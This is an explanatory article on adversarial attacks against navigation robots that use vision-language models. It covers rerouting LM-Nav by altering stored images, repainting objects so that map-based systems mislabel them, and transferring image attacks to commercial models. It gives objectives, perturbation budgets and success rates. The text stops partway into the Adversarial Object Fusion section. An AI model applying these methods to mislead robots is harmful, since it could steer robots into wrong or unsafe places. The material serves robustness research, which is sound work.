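# How Manipulated Scenes Mislead Navigation Robots That See Through Vision-Language Models

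## How navigation robots use vision-language models, and how an attack is measured

A navigation robot has to reach a place or find an object, often in a building it has never been in before, using a camera and usually a depth sensor. Since about 2022, many research systems have used a vision-language model (VLM), a model that learns from images and text together, for part of this work. Some VLMs score how well an image matches a phrase; OpenAI's CLIP is the best known. Others, such as GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL, take an image and answer in words. These models can already recognise objects such as sofas and fire extinguishers, so nobody has to collect labelled pictures of the building first. But the robot also inherits the model's mistakes, and someone may be able to cause them on purpose by repainting an object, sticking up a patch, changing the lamps or hanging a printed sign. Such a change to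 the surroundings is called a scene manipulation. It often includes an adversarial perturbation, a change that the attacker searched for because it makes a model err.

Two tasks recur in this research. In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the agent, the software that decides where to go, follows a written instruction to a place. In object-goal navigation, it searches an unfamiliar building for any object of a named category. One attempt at either task is called an episode. An episode ends when the agent signals that it has arrived, so the agent can fail by stopping in the wrong place as well as by getting lost.

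### One instruction, three designs

A robot told to "go past the sofa and stop at the sink" can find both on a map built before the instruction arrives. In *Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation*, Huang, Mees and colleagues (2022) recorded rooms with a colour-and-depth camera and stored VLM features in the cells of a top-down grid. Each cell holds an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the camera recorded there. The VLM turns the word "sofa" into the same kind of list, so a program can compare the two. A language model rewrites the instruction as a short piece of code that looks up the sofa and the sink and sends the robot past one to the other. An ordinary path planner then drives the robot using coordinates from the map, so the robot no longer needs its camera to locate the sink. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of instruction-following drones,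 describes such maps as active parts of decision-making rather than passive stores.

A trained policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent has seen to what it does next, does not need the lookup. In *History Aware Multimodal Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Chen, Guhur and colleagues (2021) trained one network, HAMT, to choose moves directly from words and pictures. At each place, HAMT takes in the instruction, a panorama split into separate views, and a history of all earlier panoramas and turns. It scores each neighbouring place and the option of stopping, and the agent takes the option with the highest score. The agent can pass the sofa and stop at the sink without HAMT having to label anything "sofa", because training on demonstrated routes, and then on rewards, has linked such words and views to such moves. HAMT's image encoder was first trained on ImageNet, a collection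 of photographs sorted by category, so HAMT is not strictly a VLM, but attack studies use it as the usual example of a trained navigation agent.

In the last design, a general-purpose model chooses what to do at every step. *MapGPT* (2024) does this without any navigation training. The system sends GPT-4V the instruction, the moves so far, a photograph of each direction the agent can walk in, a plain-text map of which places connect to which, and the plan from the previous step. GPT-4V writes out its reasoning, revises the plan and returns one letter, either A to stop or the letter for one of the directions. In the sofa and sink example, the plan might be to cross the living room and then look for a kitchen. But in *MapGPT*'s comparison, the prompted agent completed 43.7% of the episodes in unfamiliar buildings, against 66% for HAMT.

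### How an error spreads, and how an agent recovers

A navigation error affects the robot's later steps, whereas an error in image classification affects only the image being classified. How a navigation error carries over depends on the robot's design.

When a navigation robot uses a map, perception errors can be stored in it. *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens when the perception module, which turns camera images into labels or features for the rest of the system, misreads an object. The wrong label enters the map, the search for the named object picks the wrong cell, and the robot drives to the wrong spot. The path planner cannot detect the error because the coordinates it receives are valid. The false entry will also affect every later instruction that mentions the object until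 someone rebuilds the map. Huang and colleagues propose sharing one map among several robots, such as a drone that can fly over a table and a ground robot that must drive around it, but the robots would then share the error too. Each map cell averages the features from several views of an object, which gives some protection because a disguise that works from only one angle may be averaged out. *Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation* (2025), which extends the same method, keeps this averaging.

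An agent that decides step by step has a different weakness. If it turns left at the sofa when it should have gone straight on, and ends up in a bedroom, every later picture it takes shows a part of the house that the instruction does not describe. HAMT also keeps its old panoramas as input, so a manipulated sofa can keep influencing decisions after the agent has left the room. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker who wants to lead an agent along a chosen route has to influence a series of choices, some of them made when the object may be out of sight.

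However, the agent gets more than one look. It may see the sofa from the other side, or notice that the bedroom has no sink, and turn back. *MapGPT* reports how often this happened on REVERIE, a dataset whose instructions describe a target object without giving directions. The agent returned to a place it had already visited in 49% of cases, and in 80% of those it corrected a wrong path at least once. NavGPT, an earlier prompted agent without a map, turned back in only 18% of cases and corrected itself in 53% of those. Correcting a mistake did not guarantee reaching the target, and MapGPT's success rate on REVERIE was 31.6%. The agents also made these mistakes without any attack. Recovering from an attack is probably harder, because a repainted sofa is still there when the agent comes back, and a disturbance that covers every camera frame leaves no clean view.

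### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can tamper with the scene, the camera lens, the image data or the instruction. Each requires a different kind of access.

To change the scene, an attacker needs access only to the surroundings, not to the robot, and a visitor, a cleaner or the building's owner has that. Changing what the lens lets through, for instance with a translucent film, requires physical access to the camera. Changing the image data, the numbers that pass from the camera to the model, requires breaking into the robot's software. Yang and colleagues chose to alter an object in the room because this assumes neither kind of access. Xie and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers target the instruction instead, searching for a string of text that, when appended to a command, misleads the language model that does the planning. This requires access to the channel that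 carries commands, or simply permission to give them. A printed sign is hard to classify because it is an object in the scene but may affect the model as an instruction would.

An attacker who can reach the sofa must still work out how to paint it. Many studies assume white-box access, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute which change does the most harm. Yang and colleagues assume this and a 3D model of the building. In the black-box case, the attacker lacks the weights and can either prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one (this is called transfer) or try out changes on the target and observe the results. A black-box attacker can still have a good deal of access that someone watching a delivery robot cross a hotel lobby would not. In *AdvNav*, Li and Jiang (2026) let the attacker repeatedly feed altered images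 to the agent and read the probability of every possible move, as well as the final navigation scores.

In a simulator, every attack is a change to data, so whether it counts as an attack on the scene depends on how faithfully it imitates a real, physical change. Yang and colleagues alter the surface of a 3D object and render it from each position, so that it looks like the same object from everywhere. Li and Jiang overlay the same pattern on every frame and compare it to haze or dust on the lens, but their experiment changes the image data rather than the simulated scene.

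### Simulators and datasets

Much of the evidence comes from the same few virtual buildings. Matterport3D is a collection of scans of 90 real buildings, including homes, offices, churches and hotels. The Matterport3D simulator shows the agent panoramic photographs taken at fixed viewpoints. The agent jumps from one viewpoint to a neighbouring one, so it cannot stop between them or collide with furniture.

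The Habitat simulator renders pictures from 3D reconstructions, so the agent can move freely. Huang and colleagues used steps of 5 centimetres and turns of 1 degree. Habitat works with the reconstructions in Matterport3D and in HM3D, a larger collection of 1,000 buildings. To compare a ground robot with a drone, Huang and colleagues used a third simulator, AI2-THOR, because it supports several kinds of robot body.

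The standard set of written instructions is Room-to-Room (R2R), which *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced together with the VLN task. It has 21,567 instructions, averaging 29 words each, for 7,189 routes through the Matterport3D buildings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (2020) lists the sizes of R2R's parts. The training part covers 61 buildings, "val-seen" has 1,020 new instructions in those same buildings, and "val-unseen" has 2,349 instructions in 11 buildings that are new to the agent. Attack results on val-seen therefore describe an agent in buildings where it was trained.

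*Room-Across-Room* (2020), or RxR, is the larger successor, with about 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu for some 16,500 routes. Its instructions average 78 words. *HOP* (2022) notes that the routes are no longer always the shortest, so an agent cannot do well by guessing the destination and heading straight for it. *NAVCON* (2024) uses versions of both datasets adapted for continuous movement.

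Using rendered images instead of real photographs can lower an agent's success rate even without an attack. Yang and colleagues needed rendered images because their method alters objects in the 3D reconstruction, and they measured how rendering affects HAMT before any attack. On R2R val-seen, the agent reached the goal in 75.61% of episodes with real photographs and 69.64% with rendered images. On RxR, the figures were 59.37% and 53.00%. A study that compared attacked renderings with clean photographs would therefore overstate the attack's effect by about six percentage points.

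### Measures of navigation

The success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within a set distance of the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives this distance as typically 3 metres. Xie and colleagues use 1 metre, so their rates are not directly comparable with those from R2R. The oracle success rate counts an episode if the agent comes within range at any point, even if it then moves on. When the oracle rate stays high and SR drops, the agent still comes within range of the goal but misjudges when to stop.

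Navigation error is the distance in metres between where the agent stops and the goal. Unlike SR, it shows how badly an episode failed. Measured in a straight line, it can understate the failure when the agent stops on the wrong side of a wall.

SPL, success weighted by path length, also penalises detours. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended it as the main measure for the field:

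SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. *SmallPlan* (2025) illustrates SPL with three cases. If half the episodes succeed by the shortest route, SPL is 0.5. If all of them succeed but the agent travels twice as far as it needed to, SPL is also 0.5. If half succeed at twice the shortest distance, SPL is 0.25. An attack can therefore lower SPL by making more episodes fail, by lengthening routes, or both, and SR is needed to distinguish these effects. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists further faults: the all-or-nothing success term makes the average noisy, turning on the spot does not lower the score, and scores from datasets with different path lengths are not comparable.

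In more recent SPL results, the prompted design seems to have closed its earlier gap with HAMT. Without any attack, Li and Jiang measured an SPL of about 40% for MapGPT with GPT-4V and 61% with Qwen3-VL, on 165 instructions from R2R val-unseen. HAMT scored 58%, but on all 2,349 instructions in that split, so the samples differ.

None of these measures looks at the route itself. An agent told to go past the sofa may reach the sink through the garage and still count as a full success. Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) introduced, compares the path taken with a reference path. It matches the points of the two paths in order, in the way that makes the total distance D between matched points as small as possible, and rescales the result:

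nDTW = exp(−D / (|R| · d))

where |R| is the number of points in the reference path and d is the success distance. Identical paths score 1, and the score sinks towards 0 as they part; many papers multiply it by 100. The choice of reference path decides what the number means in an attack study. Yang and colleagues compute it once against the route the user asked for, which shows disruption, and once against the route the attacker wanted, which shows control. An agent that wanders off at random does badly on both.

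### Attack success rate and the repeated-trial problem

In navigation studies, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of the episodes an agent solves without the attack that it fails under attack. Li and Jiang define it this way. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes without the attack, and 30 of those 60 fail with it, ASR is 30/60, or 50%. The success rate (SR) falls by at most 30 points, from 60% to 30%. It may fall by less, because the attack can also lead the agent to solve some of the 40 episodes it failed before. If it solves 5 of them, SR under attack is 35%. For a given ASR, the gap between ASR and the drop in SR is wider for weaker agents. An attack with an ASR of 50% can lower a clean SR of 20% by at most 10 points.

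Not every paper defines ASR this way. Xie and colleagues define it as the rate at which the attack misleads the perception module's predictions. That rate can be high while navigation suffers little, because mistaking a chair for a table, for example, does no harm when the robot is going to the sink.

A more serious problem arises when the attacker gets many tries. Suppose an agent normally solves an episode but fails it by chance 10% of the time. If a study runs that episode ten times, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. In general, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a chance failure rate p and k independent tries. A search that tests up to ten disturbances and stops at the first failure would therefore "succeed" on about 65% of such episodes even if none of the disturbances had any effect. A study can control for this by repeating the unaltered run equally often and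 counting failures by the same rule.

In practice, the number of tries is much larger than ten. Li and Jiang allow up to 20 rounds per instruction with 10 candidate disturbances per round, or up to 200 runs. Their HAMT search used 6.77 rounds on average, or about 68 runs if it tried every candidate. Over 68 runs, a chance failure rate of 1% per run would produce at least one failure in about half of all episodes. Their tables list an ASR of 0 for the agent without an attack, but this is true by definition, because an episode solved in the clean run cannot also have failed in it, so it doesn't measure how often the agent fails by chance. They report no repeated clean runs.

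How much this matters depends on the agent. HAMT has fixed weights and always takes the move with the highest score, so the same pictures should lead to the same route and p should be close to zero. A prompted model may answer the same question differently each time, especially when it runs as a service on someone else's computers, so it needs the control.

For an agent that always behaves the same way, comparing the attack with random disturbances is more useful, because it shows how much of the attack's success comes from the search method and how much from the number of attempts. In one such test by Li and Jiang, random search reached an ASR of 23.40% and the full method reached 47.87%. Another quick check, which works for either kind of agent, is to run the episode ten more times with the disturbance the search chose and ten times without it. If the disturbance succeeded only by luck,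 the agent will fail no more often with it than without it.

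## Altered landmark images: why the weakness of image models carries over

A robot that finds landmarks with CLIP compares two lists of numbers, and an attacker can change one of them without visibly changing the image it was computed from. Researchers had long known that image classifiers have this weakness. In 2024, a group at Florida State University used it to change the routes that LM-Nav, an outdoor navigation system, plans from written instructions. Models that answer in words have the same weakness because they process images with the same kind of encoder.

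### How CLIP matches a picture with a phrase

CLIP uses one encoder for pictures and another for phrases, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Training on a huge collection of captioned pictures brings the embeddings of a picture and its own caption close together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To compare a picture's embedding u with a phrase's embedding v, a program computes their cosine similarity:

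cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Their lengths cancel out, so the result depends only on direction.

A system looking for "a fire hydrant" computes this score for every stored picture and favours the picture with the highest. It doesn't separately check for a hydrant, so it treats a picture of a lawn as a picture of a hydrant if the embedding points in the right direction. Because only the ranking matters, an attacker can either raise the score of a wrong picture or lower the score of the right one.

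### Why tiny changes add up

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Take each as a value between 0 and 1, and suppose that one output of the model is simply a weighted sum of them:

y = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. All the small effects then push the output the same way, and it shifts by

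Δy = ε · Σ |wᵢ| = ε · n · (mean of |wᵢ|)

where n is the number of inputs. Let ε be 4/255, which is four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and let the mean absolute weight be 0.001. The shift is then 0.0157 × 150,528 × 0.001, or about 2.4, although no input has moved by more than 1.6% of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had the size 0.001, their typical effect would be about 0.006, almost 390 times smaller. A model can therefore cope well with camera noise and still fail on a change that is just as faint but coordinated.

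In a real encoder, the picture passes through many layers, so each pixel's effective weight changes with the picture. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each input, is therefore accurate only close to the current picture. Attackers take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat this dozens or thousands of times. The linear sum explains why the attack is possible, but it cannot predict how far a particular embedding will move.

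To measure how quickly the gradient changes, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, cut two overlapping crops from one picture and compared the gradients in the area they shared. Once the shared area was less than 80% of the combined area, the cosine similarity of the gradients fell below 0.1, so the two crops implied almost unrelated pixel changes. The encoders are vision transformers, which divide a picture into a fixed grid of square patches, so even a small shift changes the content of every patch. ResNet-50, an older type of network without such a grid, gave consistent gradients when the crops overlapped widely. To compensate, Zhao and colleagues averaged the gradients of ten crops at each step.

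A robot's view changes as it moves, so an alteration computed for one stored image may not work from half a metre further on. An attacker who wants to alter a real object therefore has to optimise the alteration over many views at once.

### Rerouting LM-Nav

LM-Nav, which Shah and colleagues published in 2022, plans with pictures from a robot's earlier recording of a site. The system turns the recording into a graph. Each node is a place with a front view, a rear view and a GPS position, and links join places that the robot can drive between. A language model then reduces the instruction to a list of landmarks, such as "a fire hydrant" and "a trailer", and CLIP scores every node against every landmark. The system searches for the route with the highest total, adding the CLIP scores of the landmarks in order and subtracting a penalty for distance travelled.

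In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) try to make this search end at a node they choose. Their method starts with the shortest path from the robot's position to that destination. For each landmark in turn, it picks the node on the path that already resembles the landmark most, and it assigns the last landmark to the destination. It then alters the pictures at these nodes to match the landmark names. If other nodes in the graph still score higher for a landmark, the method also alters their pictures, so that their embeddings resemble that of the stored picture that fits the landmark least.

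Both kinds of alteration minimise the same quantity:

L = ½ ‖f(x₀ + Δx) − t‖²

Here f is CLIP's image encoder, x₀ is the original picture, Δx is the change to its pixels, and t is the target embedding of either a phrase or another picture. The optimisation ran for 12,000 steps, with a target cosine similarity of 0.75 for a phrase or 0.95 for a picture.

A similarity of 0.75 between an image and a phrase is far higher than an accurate description normally gets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, had three VLMs describe unaltered photographs and scored the descriptions with the same version of CLIP that LM-Nav uses (ViT-L/14). The average scores were between 0.26 and 0.28. An altered picture that reaches 0.75 would therefore score higher than any unaltered picture of a hydrant.

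The objective does not limit how much the pixels can change, but the changes stayed small. For pictures matched to phrases, the average signal-to-noise ratio was 40.45 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.4 brightness steps out of 255. Pictures matched to other pictures changed slightly less.

Islam and colleagues say they altered a minimal number of pictures but do not give the number. Their method changes at least one node per landmark, and the two routes they show in detail have five and four landmarks. Few competing nodes should remain once an altered picture scores 0.75, so they probably altered only a small part of the graph.

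They tested ten routes in each of two graphs, one with 278 nodes and one with 241:

| Measure | Larger graph | Smaller graph |
|---|---|---|
| Route ends somewhere other than intended | 100% | 100% |
| Altered node accepted as the landmark | 91.7% | 79.9% |
| Overlap with the attacker's path | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Route ends at the attacker's node | 90% | 30% |

The 100% in the first row shows that the attack disrupts navigation, since any wrong destination counts. The last row is a better measure of control over the destination. There, the attack succeeded on nine routes out of ten in one graph and three out of ten in the other. Islam and colleagues trace the failures to the way LM-Nav adds scores. An altered picture for an early landmark sometimes scored so highly that the search ended there instead of continuing to the attacker's node. With ten routes per graph, each route is worth ten percentage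 points, so much of the gap between the graphs may come from the choice of routes. The experiments ran on a workstation with recorded data, and "arrival" appears to mean that the planned route ended at the right node, not that a robot drove there.

The attack also needs a lot of access. The attacker has to replace files in the robot's picture store, which amounts to breaking into the robot or its server. They also have to know which encoder the system uses, but this is easy to meet because CLIP's weights are public. Islam and colleagues suggest that their method could also design physical objects to place in the scene, but they did not build any. Their altered pictures may not have worked through a camera anyway. Faint added noise moves the embeddings of altered pictures much more than those of ordinary ones, and the same paper proposes a detector based on this difference.

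### Models that answer in words

A VLM that describes a scene or picks a direction has much the same first stage, though it does not compare cosine scores. An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, a small connecting network converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the embeddings of a tank resemble those of an ambulance, it has little other information to tell them apart.

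Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this by computing the attack on the image encoder alone. The encoder has only 670 million of the 3.7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 125 million of the 7.8 billion in FastVLM. They attacked 1,000 photographs, using 50 gradient steps on each. One version of the attack only had to make the model's description wrong, and the other had to make the model describe a specific other photograph, chosen at random. A separate language model judged the results.

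When each input could change by up to 0.05, all four models gave wrong descriptions in at least 93% of cases. Forcing a chosen description was much harder. It worked in 41% of cases for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the permitted change to 0.20 raised the success rate to 25% for Qwen2.5-VL but left it at 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. In the linear picture, four times the change would produce four times the shift, so a real network clearly departs from it here.

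People can probably see some changes of these sizes, although Zini and colleagues call them imperceptible. A limit of 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps, and 0.20 is 51. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick out altered pictures, they recognised 42% of those changed by up to 16 steps and 27% of those changed by up to 8. The 93% figure also depends on the language model used as the judge. If it treats two wordings of the same scene as different, it would count some failed attacks as successes.

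For a robot, the gap between the two versions of the attack matters more than either figure. Almost anyone with the encoder's weights can make the model misdescribe what the camera records, but to steer the robot, an attacker would need to make the model report a particular false thing, which is far less certain to work.

### Making one object vanish or appear

A completely wrong description may also do less harm than it seems to. *ADVEDM* (2025), a NeurIPS paper on attacks against VLMs that control vehicles and robot arms, gives a driving example in which an ordinary attack led the model to describe a road scene as a plate of fruit on a table with a cat nearby. This made no sense for a model that had been told it was driving, so the model declined to make a decision. A vehicle that stops with an error is less dangerous than one that drives on because it has missed the truck ahead.

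The paper's method therefore changes one object in the description and tries to leave the rest unchanged. To remove an object, it uses the encoder's embeddings to compare each patch of the picture with the object's name, and marks the 20% of patches that match best. It then optimises the pixels for three goals at once: to move the embedding of the whole picture away from the object's name, to make the encoder process the marked patches as if they were blank, and to keep the other patches' embeddings and their weight in the encoder's calculations unchanged. To add an object, the method alters a 100 by 100 pixel area of the background so that its embeddings resemble those of a generated picture of the object. The changes are limited to 8/255 per input.

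The attacker needs the weights of the image and text encoders but not the language model's. *ADVEDM* calls this grey-box access and argues that it is realistic because developers usually fine-tune the language model on private data but use a public encoder unchanged. The main test covered 1,000 photographs and five VLMs: BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA, Otter and OpenFlamingo. On average, the target object disappeared from the description in 76.8% of cases, and an invented object appeared in 70.2%.

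Two of three older attacks removed the target more often than the new method (83% and 85%), and the third did so slightly less often (74%), but only 11% to 19% of the other objects in the original description survived these attacks. The new method preserved 66.7% of the other objects when removing an object and 71.6% when adding one, so it leaves the rest of the description only roughly intact. Some of that loss may not come from the attack, because a VLM does not always list the same objects when it describes an image twice.

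The advantage is much clearer when the model has to make a decision. In tests on two driving datasets, with 100 road scenes from each, an attack counted as successful only if the model gave a valid decision that was wrong in the intended way. Removing an object succeeded in 74.5% and 80.8% of cases and adding one in 71.5% and 76.3%, compared with less than 20% for the older attacks. On 100 photographs of objects on a table, with instructions for a robot arm, the rates were 68.8% for removing an object and 64.5% for adding one.

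None of these tests involved a robot navigating a building, but the method would suit that task. An agent searching for a sink will stop if its model wrongly reports one, and an agent told to turn at the sofa will keep going if the model's description omits the sofa. In both cases the rest of the scene still makes sense, so the agent has no obvious sign that the description is wrong.

The attack is weaker when the attacker has no access to the encoder. In tests on commercial models, using pictures prepared on four public encoders and double the permitted change (16/255), removal worked in 58% of cases on GPT-4o, 55% on Gemini and 60% on Claude. The success rate for addition fell further than the rate for removal. All the attacks were digital, meaning that the attacker alters the picture on its way to the model, for example by intercepting network traffic. The paper leaves physical patches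 to later work.

### How well attacks carry over between encoders

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two conditions that an attacker must meet when preparing a picture on a substitute encoder. The change must shift the embeddings of the target's encoder as well as the substitute's, and the shifted embeddings must change what the language model writes.

How well an attack transfers from one image encoder to another depends on how closely the two are related. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that must respect price limits, developed its attack on CLIP ViT-L/14 and succeeded against that encoder in about 82% of cases. The success rate fell to 52% on EVA-CLIP, a close relative, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper describes these rounded figures as preliminary.

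Zhao and colleagues compared ten encoders over 1,000 pictures and found a similar pattern. Attacks made on one small CLIP model had transfer scores of 0.53 to 0.61 on three other small CLIP models, but only 0.12 to 0.27 on three versions of DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without text. They conclude that transfer is hardest between encoders with different patch sizes. However, all three DINOv2 models use the same patch size, so the effect of patch size is difficult to separate from the effect of training.

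The second hurdle is that a VLM may rely on different parts of an image than its encoder does. Zhang and colleagues mapped which patches mattered most to CLIP and which mattered most to LLaVA, a VLM built on a CLIP encoder, when it described the same picture. They took the top 20% of patches from each map and divided the number in both by the number in either. The result was 0.112, and two unrelated maps would score about 0.11 by chance, so CLIP's map is almost no help in predicting which patches LLaVA draws on. They then concentrated the pixel changes on the regions that a caption of the picture refers to, which agreed better with LLaVA's map (0.223).

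This made the attack more effective. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the only substitute model and pixel changes of up to 8/255, it spoiled 55% of LLaVA's descriptions, 39% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 41% of InternVL3's, compared with 46%, 31% and 32% for the best earlier attack tested. LLaVA was the easiest target for both attacks, as expected from its CLIP encoder.

Attackers can also prepare a picture using several encoders at once, so that the change does not depend on the quirks of any one. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 13% to 16% of the time with one substitute model and 41% with two, while adding two more raised the rate by only four points. Zhang and colleagues spoiled 80% of GPT-4o's descriptions using three CLIP encoders and random variations of the input. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives limited protection, at least when the attacker controls the picture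 file.

### Are larger or newer models harder to fool?

The best evidence that newer models are harder to fool comes from repeating one attack on successive generations. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with a method called M-Attack, which makes random crops of one picture resemble random crops of another. Zhao and colleagues ran it again on later models. It still reached 98% on GPT-5 but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Their own improved version, with changes of up to 16/255 and 100 pairs of pictures for the newer models, gave these results:

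| Developer | Earlier models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 99%, GPT-5 100% | GPT-6 Astra 60%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61%, GPT-6 Luna 76% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 67% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 95% |

Both the models and the judge changed between the columns. GPT-4o judged the earlier models' answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the newer models' answers. A stricter judge could explain some of OpenAI's improvement, but not most of it, because GPT-6.1 Sol scored the attack at 95% or more on the newer Claude and Gemini models. OpenAI's recent models do seem to resist this attack better, but Anthropic's became more vulnerable, so a later release doesn't guarantee better resistance.

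The exact success rates call for some caution. At the same limit on pixel changes, they ranged from 58% to 76% across Zhao and colleagues' runs on GPT-6 Luna, and the rate was 53% for GPT-6 Astra in a larger test with 1,000 pairs. Success was also defined loosely. On GPT-6 Astra, only 20% of the answers contained all the keywords that people had assigned to the target picture.

OpenAI's models also show no sign of becoming more resistant to attacks that only have to make the description wrong. Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 80.0% of pictures with GPT-4o and 81.7% with the newer GPT-5.4.

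A larger model often has the same image encoder as a smaller one. Zini and colleagues point out that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL shares its encoder with the 3-billion version, so a picture that shifts the embeddings in one shifts them in the other. A larger language model might make better sense of the damaged embeddings, but they did not test this. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) tested two sizes of BLIP-2 by asking them whether pictures were authentic. The larger model did worse. Altered pictures shifted the answers of the 6.7-billion-parameter model by about 1.1 on the study's scale and those of the 2.7-billion model by about 0.2. According to Zhao and colleagues, the public BLIP-2 models all share one image encoder, so the difference must come from the rest of the model. A single pair of models is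 too little evidence for a general rule about size.

Giving a model more time to reason may also help it resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 models withstood a variety of attacks better when they reasoned for longer, though with important exceptions. Altered pictures seem to be one of them. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), LLaVA described attacked pictures and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified them from the descriptions. Letting Claude reason for up to 16,000 tokens did not improve the results, presumably because the descriptions no longer contained the information it needed. VLMs with adversarially trained encoders did better on such pictures.

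Models that can inspect the picture themselves have not done much better. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98% of pictures with o3, which sometimes detected something odd and zoomed in on it but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target. The success rate on GPT-5 was 100% with little reasoning and 99% with a lot.

On this evidence, a model's encoder matters more to its resistance than its size or age, neither of which is a good guide. A transfer attack can fail because the target's encoder is hard to fool or just because it differs from the substitutes, and the GPT-6 results leave open how much each reason contributed. Zhao and colleagues chose their four CLIP encoders by testing them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, which puts those older models at a disadvantage. When they added two encoders of other types, the attack's success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra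 and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol, so at least part of the apparent resistance came from the choice of substitutes. Only a test with the model's own weights could show how hard its encoder is to fool, and outside researchers do not have them. A robot that runs an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL lacks the protection of private weights, since anyone can download its encoder and prepare the attack on it.

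## Repainted objects in a robot's map: the Adversarial Object Fusion study

Altering one picture, as in the attack on LM-Nav, would barely change a map that averages many views of the same chair, so the attacker has to alter the chair itself. In a May 2025 preprint marked "Under review", Xie and colleagues describe a method for this called Adversarial Object Fusion (AdvOF). It computes a new colouring for one object so that the robot's VLM mistakes a chair for a table, for example, while the rest of the room keeps its correct labels.

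### Looking up a phrase in a map

Xie and colleagues attacked four navigation systems. VLMaps, by Huang and colleagues, stores VLM features in a top-down grid. CLIP-Fields replaces the grid with a small network trained to return such features for any point in the room. CoW (CLIP on Wheels) explores an unfamiliar building and uses CLIP to find the parts of each camera image that match an object's name. ORION searches for personal objects, such as one user's own mug, and talks with the user along the way.

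The paper describes all four with a single scheme, although the scheme fits VLMaps best. The robot looks up each landmark in a map of VLM features and heads for the cell with the highest score, or explores if it has not yet seen anything that matches.

In VLMaps, a model called LSeg gives every pixel its own embedding, in the same feature space as CLIP's embeddings of phrases. The depth image shows how far away each pixel's surface is, so the program can work out which grid cell the pixel belongs to. Each cell stores the average embedding of its pixels, which come from many pictures and from surfaces at different heights, such as a lamp and the table under it. Huang and colleagues recorded 12,096 pictures to map ten scenes, or about 1,200 per scene, so a chair in the middle of a room may well appear in dozens of pictures.

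Suppose that three cells of a map hold a chair, a sofa and a table, and that someone repaints the chair to look like a table to the VLM. The scores below are illustrative:

| Cell | "Chair" score before | "Chair" score after | "Table" score before | "Table" score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chair) | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| B (sofa) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C (table) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

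Before the repainting, a robot looking for a chair goes to cell A. Afterwards, cell B has the highest "chair" score, so the robot drives to the sofa there, even though the sofa and its score have not changed. A robot looking for a table now goes to the repainted chair, because the chair's "table" score of 0.81 is higher than the real table's 0.60. Repainting one object can therefore send the robot to the wrong place when it is looking for either of two kinds of object.

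VLMaps instead gives each cell the best-fitting label from a list that the user supplies, which often includes "other" as a catch-all. For the attack to work, another label must score higher than "chair" in the repainted chair's cell, as it does here. If the attacker only wants to hide the chair, it is enough for "other" to score higher.

### Why one angle is not enough

Because a cell stores an average, its score for a phrase is the average of the scores that its pixels would get separately. Let f be the share of the cell's pixels that come from views in which the repainting works, s₁ the score in those views and s₀ the score in the others. The cell's score is then

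S = f · s₁ + (1 − f) · s₀

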